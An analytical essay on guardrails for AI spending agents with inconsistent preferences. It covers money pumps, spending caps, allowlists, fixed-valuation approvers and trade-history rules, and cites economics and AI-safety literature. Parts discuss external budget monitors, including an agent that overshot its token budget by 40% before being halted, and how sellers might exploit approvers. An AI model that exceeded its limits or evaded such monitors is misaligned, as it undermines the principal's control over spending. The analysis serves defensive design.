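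On 20 groups, Kotawala showed each component the full list of outcomes, the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and the other components' answers. This lowered the average residual from 0.519 to 0.298, but the residual stayed above zero in every group. Replacing the answers with the nearest consistent ones removed it, but that requires an explicit list of the constraints. Most of the tests simulated the division of labour, so the percentages may not carry over to deployed agents.

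A rule that only blocks trades is less prone to this problem. If a model judges each trade separately and its preferences contain no cycle, such a rule can't create one, because the model proposed every trade that is executed. A rule that alters proposals can create a cycle. Suppose a model ranks plans by quality and pays $1 to upgrade from A to B, while a rule moves the agent back to A, the cheapest plan, at every renewal for another $1. The model and the rule each follow a consistent ranking, but together they make the agent lose $2 every time the plan renews.

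## Spending caps and allowlists: what they stop and what inconsistencies they add

Most rules for agents that spend money either limit an amount or restrict purchases to a list. Some help a model with cyclic preferences much more than others. The table applies several rules to the running example, in which the agent starts with plan A and judges each offer on its own, and the seller keeps offering the next switch for $1. The last column compares the final plan's value to the principal, minus the fees, with the $50 at the start.

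| Rule | Switches completed | Final plan | Fees | Change for the principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most $5 per purchase | No limit | Depends on when the seller stops | $3 a lap | −$3 a lap |
| At most $10 in total | 10 | B | $10 | −$8 |
| At most $10 a month, after three months | 30 | A | $30 | −$30 |
| No switch from A to B | 0 | A | $0 | $0 |
| No switch from B to C | 1 | B | $1 | +$1 |
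| No switch from C to A | 2 | C | $2 | −$1 |

### Limits on amounts

The $5 limit never blocks anything, because each fee is only $1. To stop the pump, the limit would have to be under $1, which would also stop the one switch worth making. Per-purchase limits protect against a single large mistake, but not against a money pump, which works through many small purchases.

The cumulative $10 cap stops the pump. Three laps cost $9 and bring the agent back to A, and the tenth dollar buys B, so the principal ends up with a $52 plan after paying $10. But the model's preferences still form a cycle, and if the cap renews every month, the seller can continue where the last month ended. The principal loses $8 in the first month and $11 in each of the next two, because in those months the plan also drops by $1 in value. The pattern then repeats, and the seller collects the full $120 over a year.

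The size of the cap matters less when the trades are this small. AP2's sample budget of $1,000 would still let the principal lose $998, while its sample recurrence rule, one payment a month and at most 12 in all, would limit the loss to $12. The pump also uses up money meant for other things, so the loss includes any worthwhile purchase that the budget later blocks.

An agent that looks ahead chooses differently depending on the size of the cap. Suppose it knows that the offers will continue until it refuses one. With money for one more switch, it accepts. With money for two, it expects that accepting the first would lead to the second, and it prefers its present plan to the plan two switches away, so it refuses. With money for three, it accepts the first because it knows it will refuse the next. A $9 cap therefore leads this agent to buy B and stop, which gains the principal $1, while a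 $10 cap leads it to refuse every offer.

### Which switches to ban

Each of the three bans breaks the cycle by stopping the agent at the plan it is banned from leaving. The best ban is therefore the one on leaving B, the plan the principal values most. The starting point also matters. If the agent had started with B, a ban on switching from A to B would have let it switch to C and then to A, for a loss of $4.

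Real allowlists usually list items or payees rather than switches. Leaving C off a list of permitted items blocks the switch from B to C and gives the best result in the table. Leaving B off blocks the switch to B, which is the only good one. A list of payees is even cruder, because including the seller allows all three switches and excluding the seller keeps the agent at A.

With more plans, the operator has to break many cycles at once. The plans can be drawn as points, with an arrow for each switch that the agent would pay for. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and finding the smallest one is the minimum feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The best-known exact methods take time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n plans. That is about a million steps for 20 plans, which is easy to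 compute, but about 10¹⁸ for 60.

The problem stays NP-hard even if the agent has a strict preference between every two plans, so that exactly one arrow joins each pair and the graph is what mathematicians call a tournament. Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note in *Tournament Ranking* that polynomial-time methods for tournaments can get as close to the minimum as the user likes, though greater accuracy takes longer. Ostovari and Zarei (2026) give a fast method for tournaments in *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation* that needs at most three times the minimum.

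Without the tournament structure, approximation is harder. A crude method puts the plans in any order, sorts the arrows into those that go up the order and those that go down, and bans the smaller group, which always keeps at least half of the switches. Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner (2013), in *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, proved that if P and NP differ, no efficient method can guarantee to keep more than 14/15 of the largest possible number. Other researchers had used the Unique Games Conjecture to show that no efficient method can reliably keep more than half of that number, or keep the number of bans within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a machine-checked certificate. Those stronger limits now hold if P and NP differ.

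For an agent choosing among a dozen phone plans, computing the smallest set of bans that removes every cycle is easier than learning which switches the agent would make, since current models' choices can shift with the label on an option. The smallest set is also not necessarily the best. Any single ban in the example is a minimum feedback arc set, yet the results range from a $1 loss to a $1 gain depending on which switch is banned. A weighted version of the problem minimizes the total importance of the banned switches. The natural weight is each switch's worth to the principal, but an operator who knows that could refuse every switch worth less than its fee, which is approval against a fixed valuation.

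Permanent bans can also be broader than necessary. A cycle harms the principal only if the agent loses something by completing it, and an agent that swaps C for A may have a good reason the first time. A rule that takes earlier trades into account could block only the trade that would complete the cycle.

### What a monitor can stop in time

The $10 cap in the table takes effect exactly at the eleventh switch. A cap can be this precise for fixed-price purchases, because the payment system can check the amount before it releases the money. For metered services, such as calls to a language model, the exact charge isn't known until after use.

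*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a system of four research agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Although no seller set out to exploit them, the result was much like a money pump, because each step seemed acceptable but the steps together bought nothing.

Ye and Tan's remedy is a contract that specifies what the agent receives and must deliver, which tools it may use, its resource budgets, its time limit, what counts as success, and what ends the work. The contract requires cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, where cᵢ(t) is the amount the agent has used by time t and bᵢ is the budget. The agent's instructions can include the remaining budget, but models sometimes exceed limits that appear only in their instructions. An external monitor therefore also counts usage after each action and halts the agent when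 a budget runs out.

The monitor receives a model call's usage only when the call ends, so it can't stop a single call from exceeding the budget, though it can block the next one. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, or 40% over, by the time the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan class limits on elapsed time, on the number of calls or iterations, and on total tokens across several calls as fully enforceable, and ceilings on cost as approximate. For token budgets, the overshoot suggests that "fully enforceable" means only that no new call starts once the budget is used up.

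If no call can cost more than m and only one runs at a time, an operator can keep total spending within a budget b by having the monitor block new calls once spending passes b − m. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more general method. The system reserves any finite permission before it sends a request and settles the amount used afterwards, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the system doesn't blindly repeat the request, which for a purchase could mean paying twice.

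Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 coding problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Pairs under contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used by pairs without one. The contract pairs solved 52.9% of the problems and the others solved 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 50,000-token cap probably explains little of the reduction in tokens, because it was far above what the contract pairs typically used. Those pairs also had half as many iterations and regular updates on what they had left.

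Delegation can also defeat a spending cap. If an agent with a $10 cap could start ten helpers with $10 each, a seller could pump all ten. Ye and Tan require the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, and found no violation of this rule in 50 trials. The agent that used 56,000 tokens was in one of those trials, so the rule limited the budgets helpers were given but didn't keep every helper within its budget.

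### Within the limit, outside the purpose

Zhang's system checks separately whether an agent may perform an operation and whether the operation fits its budget, since "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures." Likewise, an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). If a company has approved a renewal with a named supplier, accepting a cheaper quote from another seller falls outside that approval.

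Financial technology firms are building payment cards that grant different kinds of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget. In the running example, a card that covers one upgrade from A to B gains the principal $1 and then stops working. A card with $10 a month for "phone plans" funds the money pump every month, and no purchase looks out of place, because every switch is to a phone plan.

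Narrow authority also has a drawback, since the agent needs fresh approval to take the cheaper quote. Companies already use similar extra checks. In one survey, 57% of finance chiefs required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. But in a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for large or risky payments. A seller who collects $1 at a time would seldom trigger one of these identity checks.

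### How a limit can make a consistent model overpay

An item worth $100 to the principal is on sale for $60 whole, or for $35 per half, with each half worth $50. A consistent model would rather pay $60 for the whole item than $70 for the two halves. But a limit of $50 per purchase blocks the $60 payment and allows both $35 payments, so the composite pays $70. A seller who knows about the limit could raise the price to $49 per half, and the composite would pay $98 for an item on sale at $60, because the model would still value each half above its price.

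This is not a money pump. The principal still comes out ahead, and the seller can't repeat the trade because a model that values the item at $100 won't sell it back cheaply. The principal is worse off only compared with the $60 offer, which the rule had blocked.

Approval thresholds can have a similar effect. If a customer requires approval above $50 and approvals are slow, the model has a reason to split a $70 purchase into two of $35. A cumulative cap removes that reason because it counts both halves toward the same total. But it can cause a different loss. Suppose the model doesn't know about a $50 cumulative cap, and the first half is useless without the second. The agent buys the first half, the cap blocks the second, and the principal has spent $35 on an item it can't use.

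A limit can also make the composite's choice between two options depend on a third that it can't have. Suppose a basic version of a product costs $40 and is worth $60, and a deluxe version costs $60 and is worth $90. Offered only the basic version, the model buys it. Offered both, it proposes the deluxe version, the $50 limit blocks the payment, and the principal gets nothing. A competitor could prevent the sale of the basic version by advertising a more attractive product priced just above the limit.

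Economists call this menu dependence. It violates *contraction consistency*, the condition that an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. Here the composite ends up with "buy nothing" when both versions are on offer, but buys the basic version when that is the only one on offer. The operator can avoid the problem by removing forbidden options before the model chooses, or by letting the model propose again after a refusal.

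People disagree about whether menu dependence is a fault. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one, but will take the medium one if a large slice is also on offer. Amartya Sen, the economist who made such examples well known, sees nothing irrational in this. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as objectives, values or norms.

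Judged by the principal's money, which provides the outside standard that Sen asks for, the composite has missed a $20 gain however one describes the menu. A common reply to the cake example is that a full description of the options removes the inconsistency, because taking the largest slice is a different act from taking the same slice when a larger one is there. One could likewise say that the composite treats "basic" and "basic, with deluxe also on offer" as different things. But enough detail of this kind can make any behaviour look consistent, as with the shopping bot that supposedly likes prices with many prime factors.

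The rule's purpose could provide a different standard. If a company caps single payments at $50 to limit the loss from any one fraudulent charge, it may prefer to pay $70 in two payments. If the cap was a rough way to save money, it has failed. Sen (1997) adds in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may reasonably depend on who does the choosing. A company might be happy for an employee to pay $60 but unwilling to let an agent do so.

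Some rules even produce the original cycle from a consistent model. In *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) study people who shortlist options by one criterion and then choose among them by another, as a hiring panel might discard candidates in certain fields and then compare publications. They prove that two criteria can together lead to cyclic choices between pairs even when neither criterion contains a cycle.

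Their three-option example applies to the three plans. Suppose the model ranks B first, A second and C third. The company prefers the supplier of C, and its rule drops B from the shortlist whenever C is available. The composite then chooses B over A, C over B (because the rule leaves only C), and A over C. If each switch costs $1, the composite loses $3 each time it goes around this cycle, just as the agent with cyclic preferences did. A plain spending limit couldn't cause this, because it never makes the agent give up a plan it already holds.

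### Limits on averages

Rules can also give an agent reason to depart later from its own plan. Most methods of planning over time rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the best plan remains the best from every later point it leads to. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that Bellman's principle can fail in such a model when a limit applies to an average over all possible outcomes.

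Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time in "bad" states, on average. With 50% probability, it enters a branch with no decision, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a point where the agent can choose a safer option that earns $10 a step, or a riskier one that earns $20 a step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. When planning from the start, the agent must reject the $20 option, because the average time in bad states would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is over the limit. Once the agent reaches the choice, however, the first branch is no longer possible and 10% is within the limit, so the best plan is now to take the $20 option.

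The same thing could happen with money. Suppose an operator allows average spending of $50 per errand. Half of the errands require an $80 item, and on the others the agent chooses between a $20 plan and a $40 plan that the principal would much prefer. To stay within the average, the agent has to decide in advance to buy the $20 plan. If a check at the shop compares only the current purchase with the $50 limit, it will let the agent buy the $40 plan, which would raise average spending to $60.

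Ordinary caps don't create this time inconsistency. A $10 cap applies to every actual sequence of purchases, not to an average over possible ones, and Haviv found that constraints of this kind avoid the problem. The agent's options shrink as it spends, but it only needs to know the remaining balance to take the cap into account. Time inconsistency is therefore mainly a concern for operators who set targets for averages, such as expected spending or the share of purchases that customers dispute.

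Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. In the errand example, one branch costs $80 and the two must average $50, so the limit at the shop becomes $20. Under that limit, the original plan is still the best one. But the agent gives up the better plan because of an expense it now knows it won't have.

The adjustment can also go badly wrong in the other direction. In another of their examples, a person wants to keep the expected frequency of being broke below 30% and has a small chance of winning the lottery. What the person does after winning barely affects that expected frequency. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan that meets the limit is to squander the winnings.

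Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should apply only to consequences that the decision can affect. Under this rule, the operator would exclude the compulsory $80 purchases and limit the others to $50. The agent would then choose the $40 plan both in advance and in the shop. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) also resolves Haviv's example, by redefining the limit in terms of future risk.

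A limit on average spending can make a coin toss the best policy. Suppose the average may not exceed $50 and the agent can buy a plan for $40 or a much better one for $60. Always buying the better plan breaks the limit, so the best permitted policy is to buy each half the time. The composite then chooses a coin toss over either plan for certain. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a toss to both of its outcomes, because the value of the toss lies between theirs. The composite therefore violates the independence axiom, even if the model inside it satisfies all four axioms. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for problems with several limits on averages, in which the number of limits restricts how much the agent has to randomize.

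## Approval against a fixed valuation

Caps and allowlists contain no information about what a plan is worth to the principal, so they can block a good switch and let a bad one through. An approver that has this information can stop the money pump completely. The operator gives the approver a fixed value v(x) for every plan x, and the approver lets the agent switch from x to y for a fee f only if

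v(y) − v(x) > f.

The proof is a matter of adding up. Let the principal's total be the value of the current plan plus the money left. Each executed switch changes the total by v(y) − v(x) − f. The rule requires this to be positive, so the total rises every time. Over n switches, from plan x₀ to plan xₙ, the values of the plans in between cancel out, and the change in the total is

v(xₙ) − v(x₀) − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) > 0.

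If a seller brings the agent back to its starting plan, the two remaining values also cancel, so the fees must add up to less than zero, which means the seller has paid the agent overall. This result holds whatever the model proposes, and the approver doesn't need a record of earlier trades.

In the running example, the approver allows only the switch from A to B, so the principal ends up $1 better off. The upfront money pump also fails. The approver rejects its opening demand of $1 for leaving the agent with plan A, because paying would add no value. It then lets the model take C for free, because C is worth $1 more than A.

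The rule guarantees a gain but not a fair share of it. If the customer's model would pay more than $1 for the switch from A to B, a seller who knew the valuation could charge $1.99 and leave the principal one cent better off.

The guarantee also depends on the approver checking every trade, including free ones. If it checks only payments, a seller could swap B for C and C for A at no charge, which the model would accept, and then charge $1 for the switch from A to B. The approver would allow that payment every time, and the principal would lose $1 each cycle.

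### Wrong values and changing values

Nobody knows exactly what a plan is worth to the principal. Suppose the approver uses a fixed value u(x) that is within e dollars of the true value v(x) for every plan. The approved switches still satisfy u(xₙ) − u(x₀) > total fees. The final plan is truly worth at least u(xₙ) − e, and the starting plan at most u(x₀) + e, so

true change in the total > −2e.

The principal's loss therefore stays below 2e however many trades occur. For example, suppose e is $2 and the approver values A at $48 instead of $50 and C at $53 instead of $51. If the model proposes switching from A to C, a seller can charge $4.99 for a switch that is really worth $1, and the principal loses $3.99. The seller can't repeat this, because the approver now allows a switch back to A only if the seller pays more than $5.

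The bound applies to the agent's total holdings. If the agent collects ten items and the approver misjudges each by up to $2, its valuation of the whole collection may be off by up to $20. The guarantee is weaker still for goods that the principal uses up. An approver that overvalues a bag of coffee by $2 can overpay by almost that much every time the coffee runs out. The rule gives the strongest protection for things like phone plans, where each new one replaces the last.

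Losses can also grow without limit if the approver's values change from one request to the next. Suppose the approver always overvalues the plan on offer by $1.50 and undervalues the current plan by the same amount. Every switch then looks $3 better than it is. The switches from B to C and from C to A each appear to add $2 of value, so the approver allows them at a fee of $1, and the principal loses $3 every lap. With a fixed valuation and errors no larger than $1.50, the principal would lose less than $3 in total.

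An operator who occasionally revises the valuation falls between these cases. If every version is within e of the truth, the loss is below 2e for each version used. An approver that judges each request afresh is, in effect, using a new version for every trade.

Against a patient seller, consistency therefore matters more than accuracy. An approver that makes occasional random mistakes can lose money indefinitely to a seller who repeats refused offers, just as a model can. Now suppose an approver has fixed but badly wrong values of $50 for A, $49 for B and $53 for C. It gives the wrong answer on two of the three switches, because it blocks the move from A to B and would allow the move from B to C. But an agent that starts with A keeps it, so the principal loses nothing. If the agent had started with B, the principal would have lost $2 on one switch, and the pump would then have stopped.

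The maximum loss still depends on how accurately the approver values products. If the approver overvalues a product by $500, the principal can lose almost $500 on one purchase, so a spending cap is useful as a second safeguard.

An operator who can't make the judgments consistent can require a margin instead. If each estimate is within e of the truth, and the approver accepts only trades with an estimated gain of more than f + 2e, every approved trade is a real gain. However, the approver will also refuse many good trades. With errors of up to $1.50, the margin is $3, and even an approver that estimated all the values correctly would refuse the switch from A to B.

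### People and language models as approvers

A person who approves an agent's purchases usually sees one request at a time. That is enough for the proof, which needs only a check on each trade, but the person may not compare the current and new phone plans on a stable scale. Asked "Upgrade your phone plan for $1?", someone who has forgotten the previous upgrade may easily say yes three times in a row.

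Laboratory auctions give some reason to doubt that people apply the rule reliably, even when they have the right numbers. Duffy (2006) points out in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* that experimenters often tell participants exactly what an item is worth to them, yet participants sometimes bid more. In 1987, one team that expected this gave participants a starting balance and excluded anyone who had used it up, which is a cumulative cap rather than an approval rule. This evidence is indirect because bidding in an auction is different from approving an agent's request, but it suggests that a request for approval should at least show the current plan and the stored value of both plans.

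A language model as the approver may do no better, because the dollar amounts current models output do not fit any single set of values. If the approver is a copy of the model that proposes the trades, it may well have the same preference cycle and approve all three switches.

The operator can avoid much of this by asking for values instead of verdicts. A person or a language model estimates each plan's value once, the system stores the number, and ordinary code compares the stored numbers. The estimates may be just as inaccurate as before, but each plan's error now stays the same in every comparison, so the 2e bound applies. When a seller offers something new, the system can add its estimated value without weakening the bound, as long as that estimate is also within e.

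That condition is hard to meet because e has to bound the model's error on everything a seller might offer. A seller who can invent products and write their descriptions can search for the one that the model overvalues most. The seller must also be unable to trigger a new estimate of a plan already on the list, for instance by renaming it after the agent has bought it.

The composite no longer needs a model without cycles, but it does need an approver without them.

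### A committee in which each member has a veto

The composite executes a trade only if the model proposes it and the approver accepts it, so either can block a trade. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, studies committees that work this way. In the main example, one member of a committee ordering pizza wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. The committee will add either topping to a plain pizza and then add the other. But it will never swap one topping for the other, because one member always objects.

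Nobody can money-pump this committee, yet no ordinary utility function describes it. Giving the two toppings equal utility doesn't work, because an indifferent chooser would be willing to swap them at no cost. Wentworth shows that for any finite set of preferences without a cycle, there is a committee whose members each maximize their own utility function and unanimously accept exactly the changes that the preferences favour. The smallest number of members such a committee needs is called the *order dimension* of the preferences.

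Wentworth's committee members all have consistent preferences, whereas the model in the running example does not. One member without cyclic preferences is still enough to prevent a cycle of executed trades, because every trade needs unanimous approval and a member who judges by a fixed valuation can't approve every step of a cycle.

The table shows what the model and the approver each do when the seller offers every possible swap at no charge.

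| Swap | Model proposes it | Approver accepts it | Executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B to C | Yes | No | No |
| C to A | Yes | No | No |
| A to C | No | Yes | No |
| C to B | No | Yes | No |
| B to A | No | No | No |

The composite ranks B above A and leaves C unranked. An agent that starts with C keeps it, although B is free and worth $1 more. The approval rule therefore guarantees only what *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* calls weak efficiency. Nobody can money-pump the composite, but it may miss sure gains because an approver can't accept a trade that the model never proposes.

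The executed trades are also weak evidence about the parts. The smallest committee that would behave like this composite has two members, one who ranks the plans B, A, C from best to worst and one who ranks them C, B, A. The real approver ranks them B, C, A, and the model has no ranking, so neither committee member corresponds to anything in the system.

Wentworth later changed position on whether such committees are stable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members have a reason to sign a contract that turns them into a single utility maximizer. In their example, two people sharing a pizza both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first likes anchovy most and the second likes it least. The second person vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and the first vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

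Each could promise to give up one of these vetoes, so that the pair can move from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni. They can let chance decide which promises take effect, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several gaps in it, such as the assumption that both people have the same beliefs about future offers.

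The argument applies to any system that prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. The composite does this, ranking B above A and leaving C unranked. But here the model makes both of the vetoes that matter, on the swaps from A to C and from C to B, and the approver, like other spending rules, can't bargain with it. The operator could get the same benefit by having the code search the seller's offers and pick the best one. The composite would then rank all three plans as the valuation does, leaving the model with tasks such as finding offers and completing forms.

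Judging one trade at a time can also block a good sequence of trades. Suppose the agent holds B, and somebody will give a plan worth $60 in exchange for C. Swapping B for C lowers the value by $1, so the approver refuses it, and the principal misses an overall gain of $8. Gjerstad and Shachat (2002), in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments*, construct a similar case with quantities, in which no sale of a single unit benefits both buyer and seller, but a sale of two units at once does. The approver can handle such cases by judging the whole package as one trade, if the other parties will commit to it. Raising the value of C because of what it might fetch later is riskier, because that value would change with the expected offers, and a dishonest seller could create false expectations.

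### Random bidders who may not trade at a loss

When swaps are free, a model that proposes trades at random would do better under this approver than the model with the cycle. Whichever plan the random model holds, it will eventually propose a swap to B, and the approver will accept that swap and reject any later swap away from B.

Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) tested something similar on a whole market. Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. The experimenters gave each buyer a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller a private cost for every unit it could sell. A buyer's profit was the value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus the cost.

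The traders in two versions of the market were computer programs that chose prices at random, with no memory, learning or strategy. In one version they could choose any price from 1 to 200, even if it meant a loss. In the other, a buyer could not bid more than its value and a seller could not ask for less than its cost. For comparison, graduate business students traded in the same kind of market. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) notes that the experiment covered five patterns of supply and demand.

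Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the most they could have earned together. Duffy gives the averages.

| Traders | Average efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Random programs, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random programs, losses banned | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

The ban was enough to make random programs slightly more efficient than people. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can partly substitute for the rationality of its traders. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder writes that the constrained strategy took one line of code, and that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

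The ban is almost the same as the approval rule. A buyer who pays p for a unit worth v gains v − p, and the ban blocks the trade if this gain is negative. The random program and the limit on its bids take the place of the model and the approver, respectively.

However, the ban alone doesn't produce an efficiency of 98.7%. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with buyers who value a unit at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and sellers with costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. If the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the five trades earn only $5 in total. The best arrangement pairs the three highest-value buyers with the three lowest-cost sellers and earns $15.

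Much of the remaining efficiency comes from the double auction. A buyer with a high value draws bids from a wider range and so tends to bid more, and the highest bid gets priority. Repeated bidding also helps. Sunder describes a simplified market in which random traders achieve an expected efficiency of 50% if the auction stops after one round, while further rounds guarantee at least 81%.

A spending agent that deals with one seller doesn't benefit from such competition, so the 98.7% can't be used to forecast its principal's gain. Efficiency also counts both sides' profits, so if a seller charged $1.99 for the switch from A to B, the trade would still count as fully efficient even though the seller took nearly all of the gain.

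Random trading programs do worse in markets where avoiding a loss requires looking ahead. Duffy describes an experiment in which sellers had to pay a large cost if they traded at all, and couldn't predict how many other sellers would trade. People were much less efficient in this market than in a standard double auction, and the random programs were significantly less efficient than people. An approver would face a similar difficulty with a membership fee that is worth paying only if enough good purchases follow.

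### Market rule or individual rationality

Gode and Sunder described the ban as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that it isn't one. A budget constraint stops a buyer from spending money it doesn't have, but the ban also stops a buyer with $100 from paying $60 for an item it values at $50. Nobody who runs a market would know how much the buyer values the item, and Gjerstad and Shachat remark that enforcing the ban would take interrogations, searches and confiscation.

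They also show formally that if a buyer's utility is its money plus the value of the goods it holds, banning it from bidding above that value is the same as making it refuse any trade that lowers its utility, which game theorists call individual rationality. The two groups of random programs therefore differed in how the traders behaved, so the experiment doesn't show that market rules work without rational traders. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random proposals can lead to an efficient outcome if nobody proposes a trade that would make them worse off.

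Gjerstad and Shachat dispute a second claim, that prices in the constrained market converge to the level where supply meets demand. In their simulations of this market, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 in markets with people. Adding a simple form of learning to the programs reduced this to 1.74. The dispute matters for explaining prices, but it doesn't affect the approval rule, which works at any price.

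Tubaro agrees that the ban is not a budget constraint, but thinks that Gjerstad and Shachat make the traders sound too rational. Their formal treatment derives demand by assuming that buyers maximize utility, which Gode and Sunder were trying not to assume. The constrained programs only avoid losses. A program assigned a value of $50 for a unit will pay $49 without trying to get it for $30. Tubaro places this behaviour between maximization and a complete lack of intelligence, and argues that the rationality of traders and the rules of the market work together. The experimenters could impose the ban from outside only because they had assigned the values themselves and could program the market to reject bids that would lose money.

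Tubaro and Duffy both point out that traders with several units must also trade the most profitable one first. Double auctions don't need this rule, and following it takes some rationality. But the rule probably wasn't essential to the result, since Gode and Sunder also reported high efficiency when each trader had only one unit.

In a later account, Sunder acknowledges that the ban is a weak form of individual rationality and that the traders are assumed to have the judgment to avoid losses. But Sunder also calls the ban "almost indistinguishable" from the rules that make traders settle their accounts, and maintains that some kinds of intelligence are built into market rules. The comparison with settling accounts is hard to accept, because a payment company can check whether a buyer has $60 without knowing the buyer's preferences, but it can't check whether the purchase is worth $60 to the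 buyer.

*Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023) adopts the critics' description, saying that the programs "randomly make welfare-improving trade proposals." Shachat is one of the critics, so this is only weak evidence that economists in general now accept it.

I think Gjerstad and Shachat are right on the main point. The rationality was in the list of values and in the check that compared every bid with the list, not in the random numbers. Calling that check part of the market doesn't remove the need for the list. An approver for a spending agent also needs such a list.

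The principal is better placed than a market organizer to supply one, so the enforcement problem is easier to solve here. But the list should stay on the principal's side, because a merchant that ran the check would see the values and could set its prices just below them. This is another reason to prefer AP2's payment conditions to its basket conditions.

Ranking plans by a single number assigned to each can't produce a cycle, even if the numbers are arbitrary. An operator can therefore remove cycles from the executed trades by writing the values down and requiring the approver to always follow them. Finding out what the plans are worth to the principal takes much more work, and neither the model's proposals nor the approver's verdicts supply that information.

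## Rules that remember earlier trades

An operator who can't say what each plan is worth can still record the agent's trades. In the running example, no single trade reveals the money pump, because the loss is visible only when the third trade returns the agent to plan A. A rule that uses the record can catch the pump without valuing the plans.

### Two ways to use the record

The simpler rule, or loop rule, blocks any trade that would return the agent to something it held before with less money than it had then. If an agent starts with A and judges each offer alone, both the loop rule and a permanent ban on switching from C to A stop it at C, when the principal has lost $1. But the loop rule would still let an agent that started with C switch to A.

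Elliott Thornley proposed a stricter rule as a policy for the agent itself, under which it never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it turned down earlier. When the agent buys B, it turns down A. It prefers A to C, so it can't go on to C. It stops at B, and the principal is $1 up.

| Starting plan | Loop rule: final plan | Change for the principal | Thornley's rule: final plan | Change for the principal |
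| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | C | −$1 | B | +$1 |
| B | A | −$4 | C | −$2 |
| C | B | −$1 | A | −$2 |

Both rules end the pump, but neither guarantees a gain. On any fixed valuation, at least one switch in the cycle must be a mistake, but the record doesn't show which one. The agent's final plan therefore depends on its starting plan. If every switch costs something, the loop rule lets the agent hold each plan only once, so with n plans and a fee of at most f per switch, the total fees can't exceed (n − 1)f, which is $2 here.

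An agent that looks ahead refuses the first switch, as it did under the permanent ban. Under the loop rule, it does so whichever plan it starts with. Under Thornley's rule, looking ahead doesn't change any of the results in the table.

Thornley meant the rule for agents without preference cycles, and for an agent with one it can forbid every available option. Suppose the agent holds B, has turned down A, and obeys the rule by refusing C. If the seller offers C again, the rule forbids accepting it because the agent prefers A, and forbids keeping B because the agent prefers C, which it has now also turned down. A rival could also use a declined offer to block a worthwhile trade. If the rival first offers to switch A for C at $1, the agent declines, and the rule then blocks the worthwhile switch to B because the agent prefers C to B. An operator can avoid both problems by counting only plans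 that the agent has held. That version still blocks every trade that the loop rule blocks, as long as the agent prefers more money to less.

### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

Thornley's rule comes from a dispute about advanced AI. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit expected utility theory. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about, and better off in none. Thornley examined the usually cited theorems and concluded that none of them proves the claim about dominated strategies.

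The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey state which preferences expected utility can represent, and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

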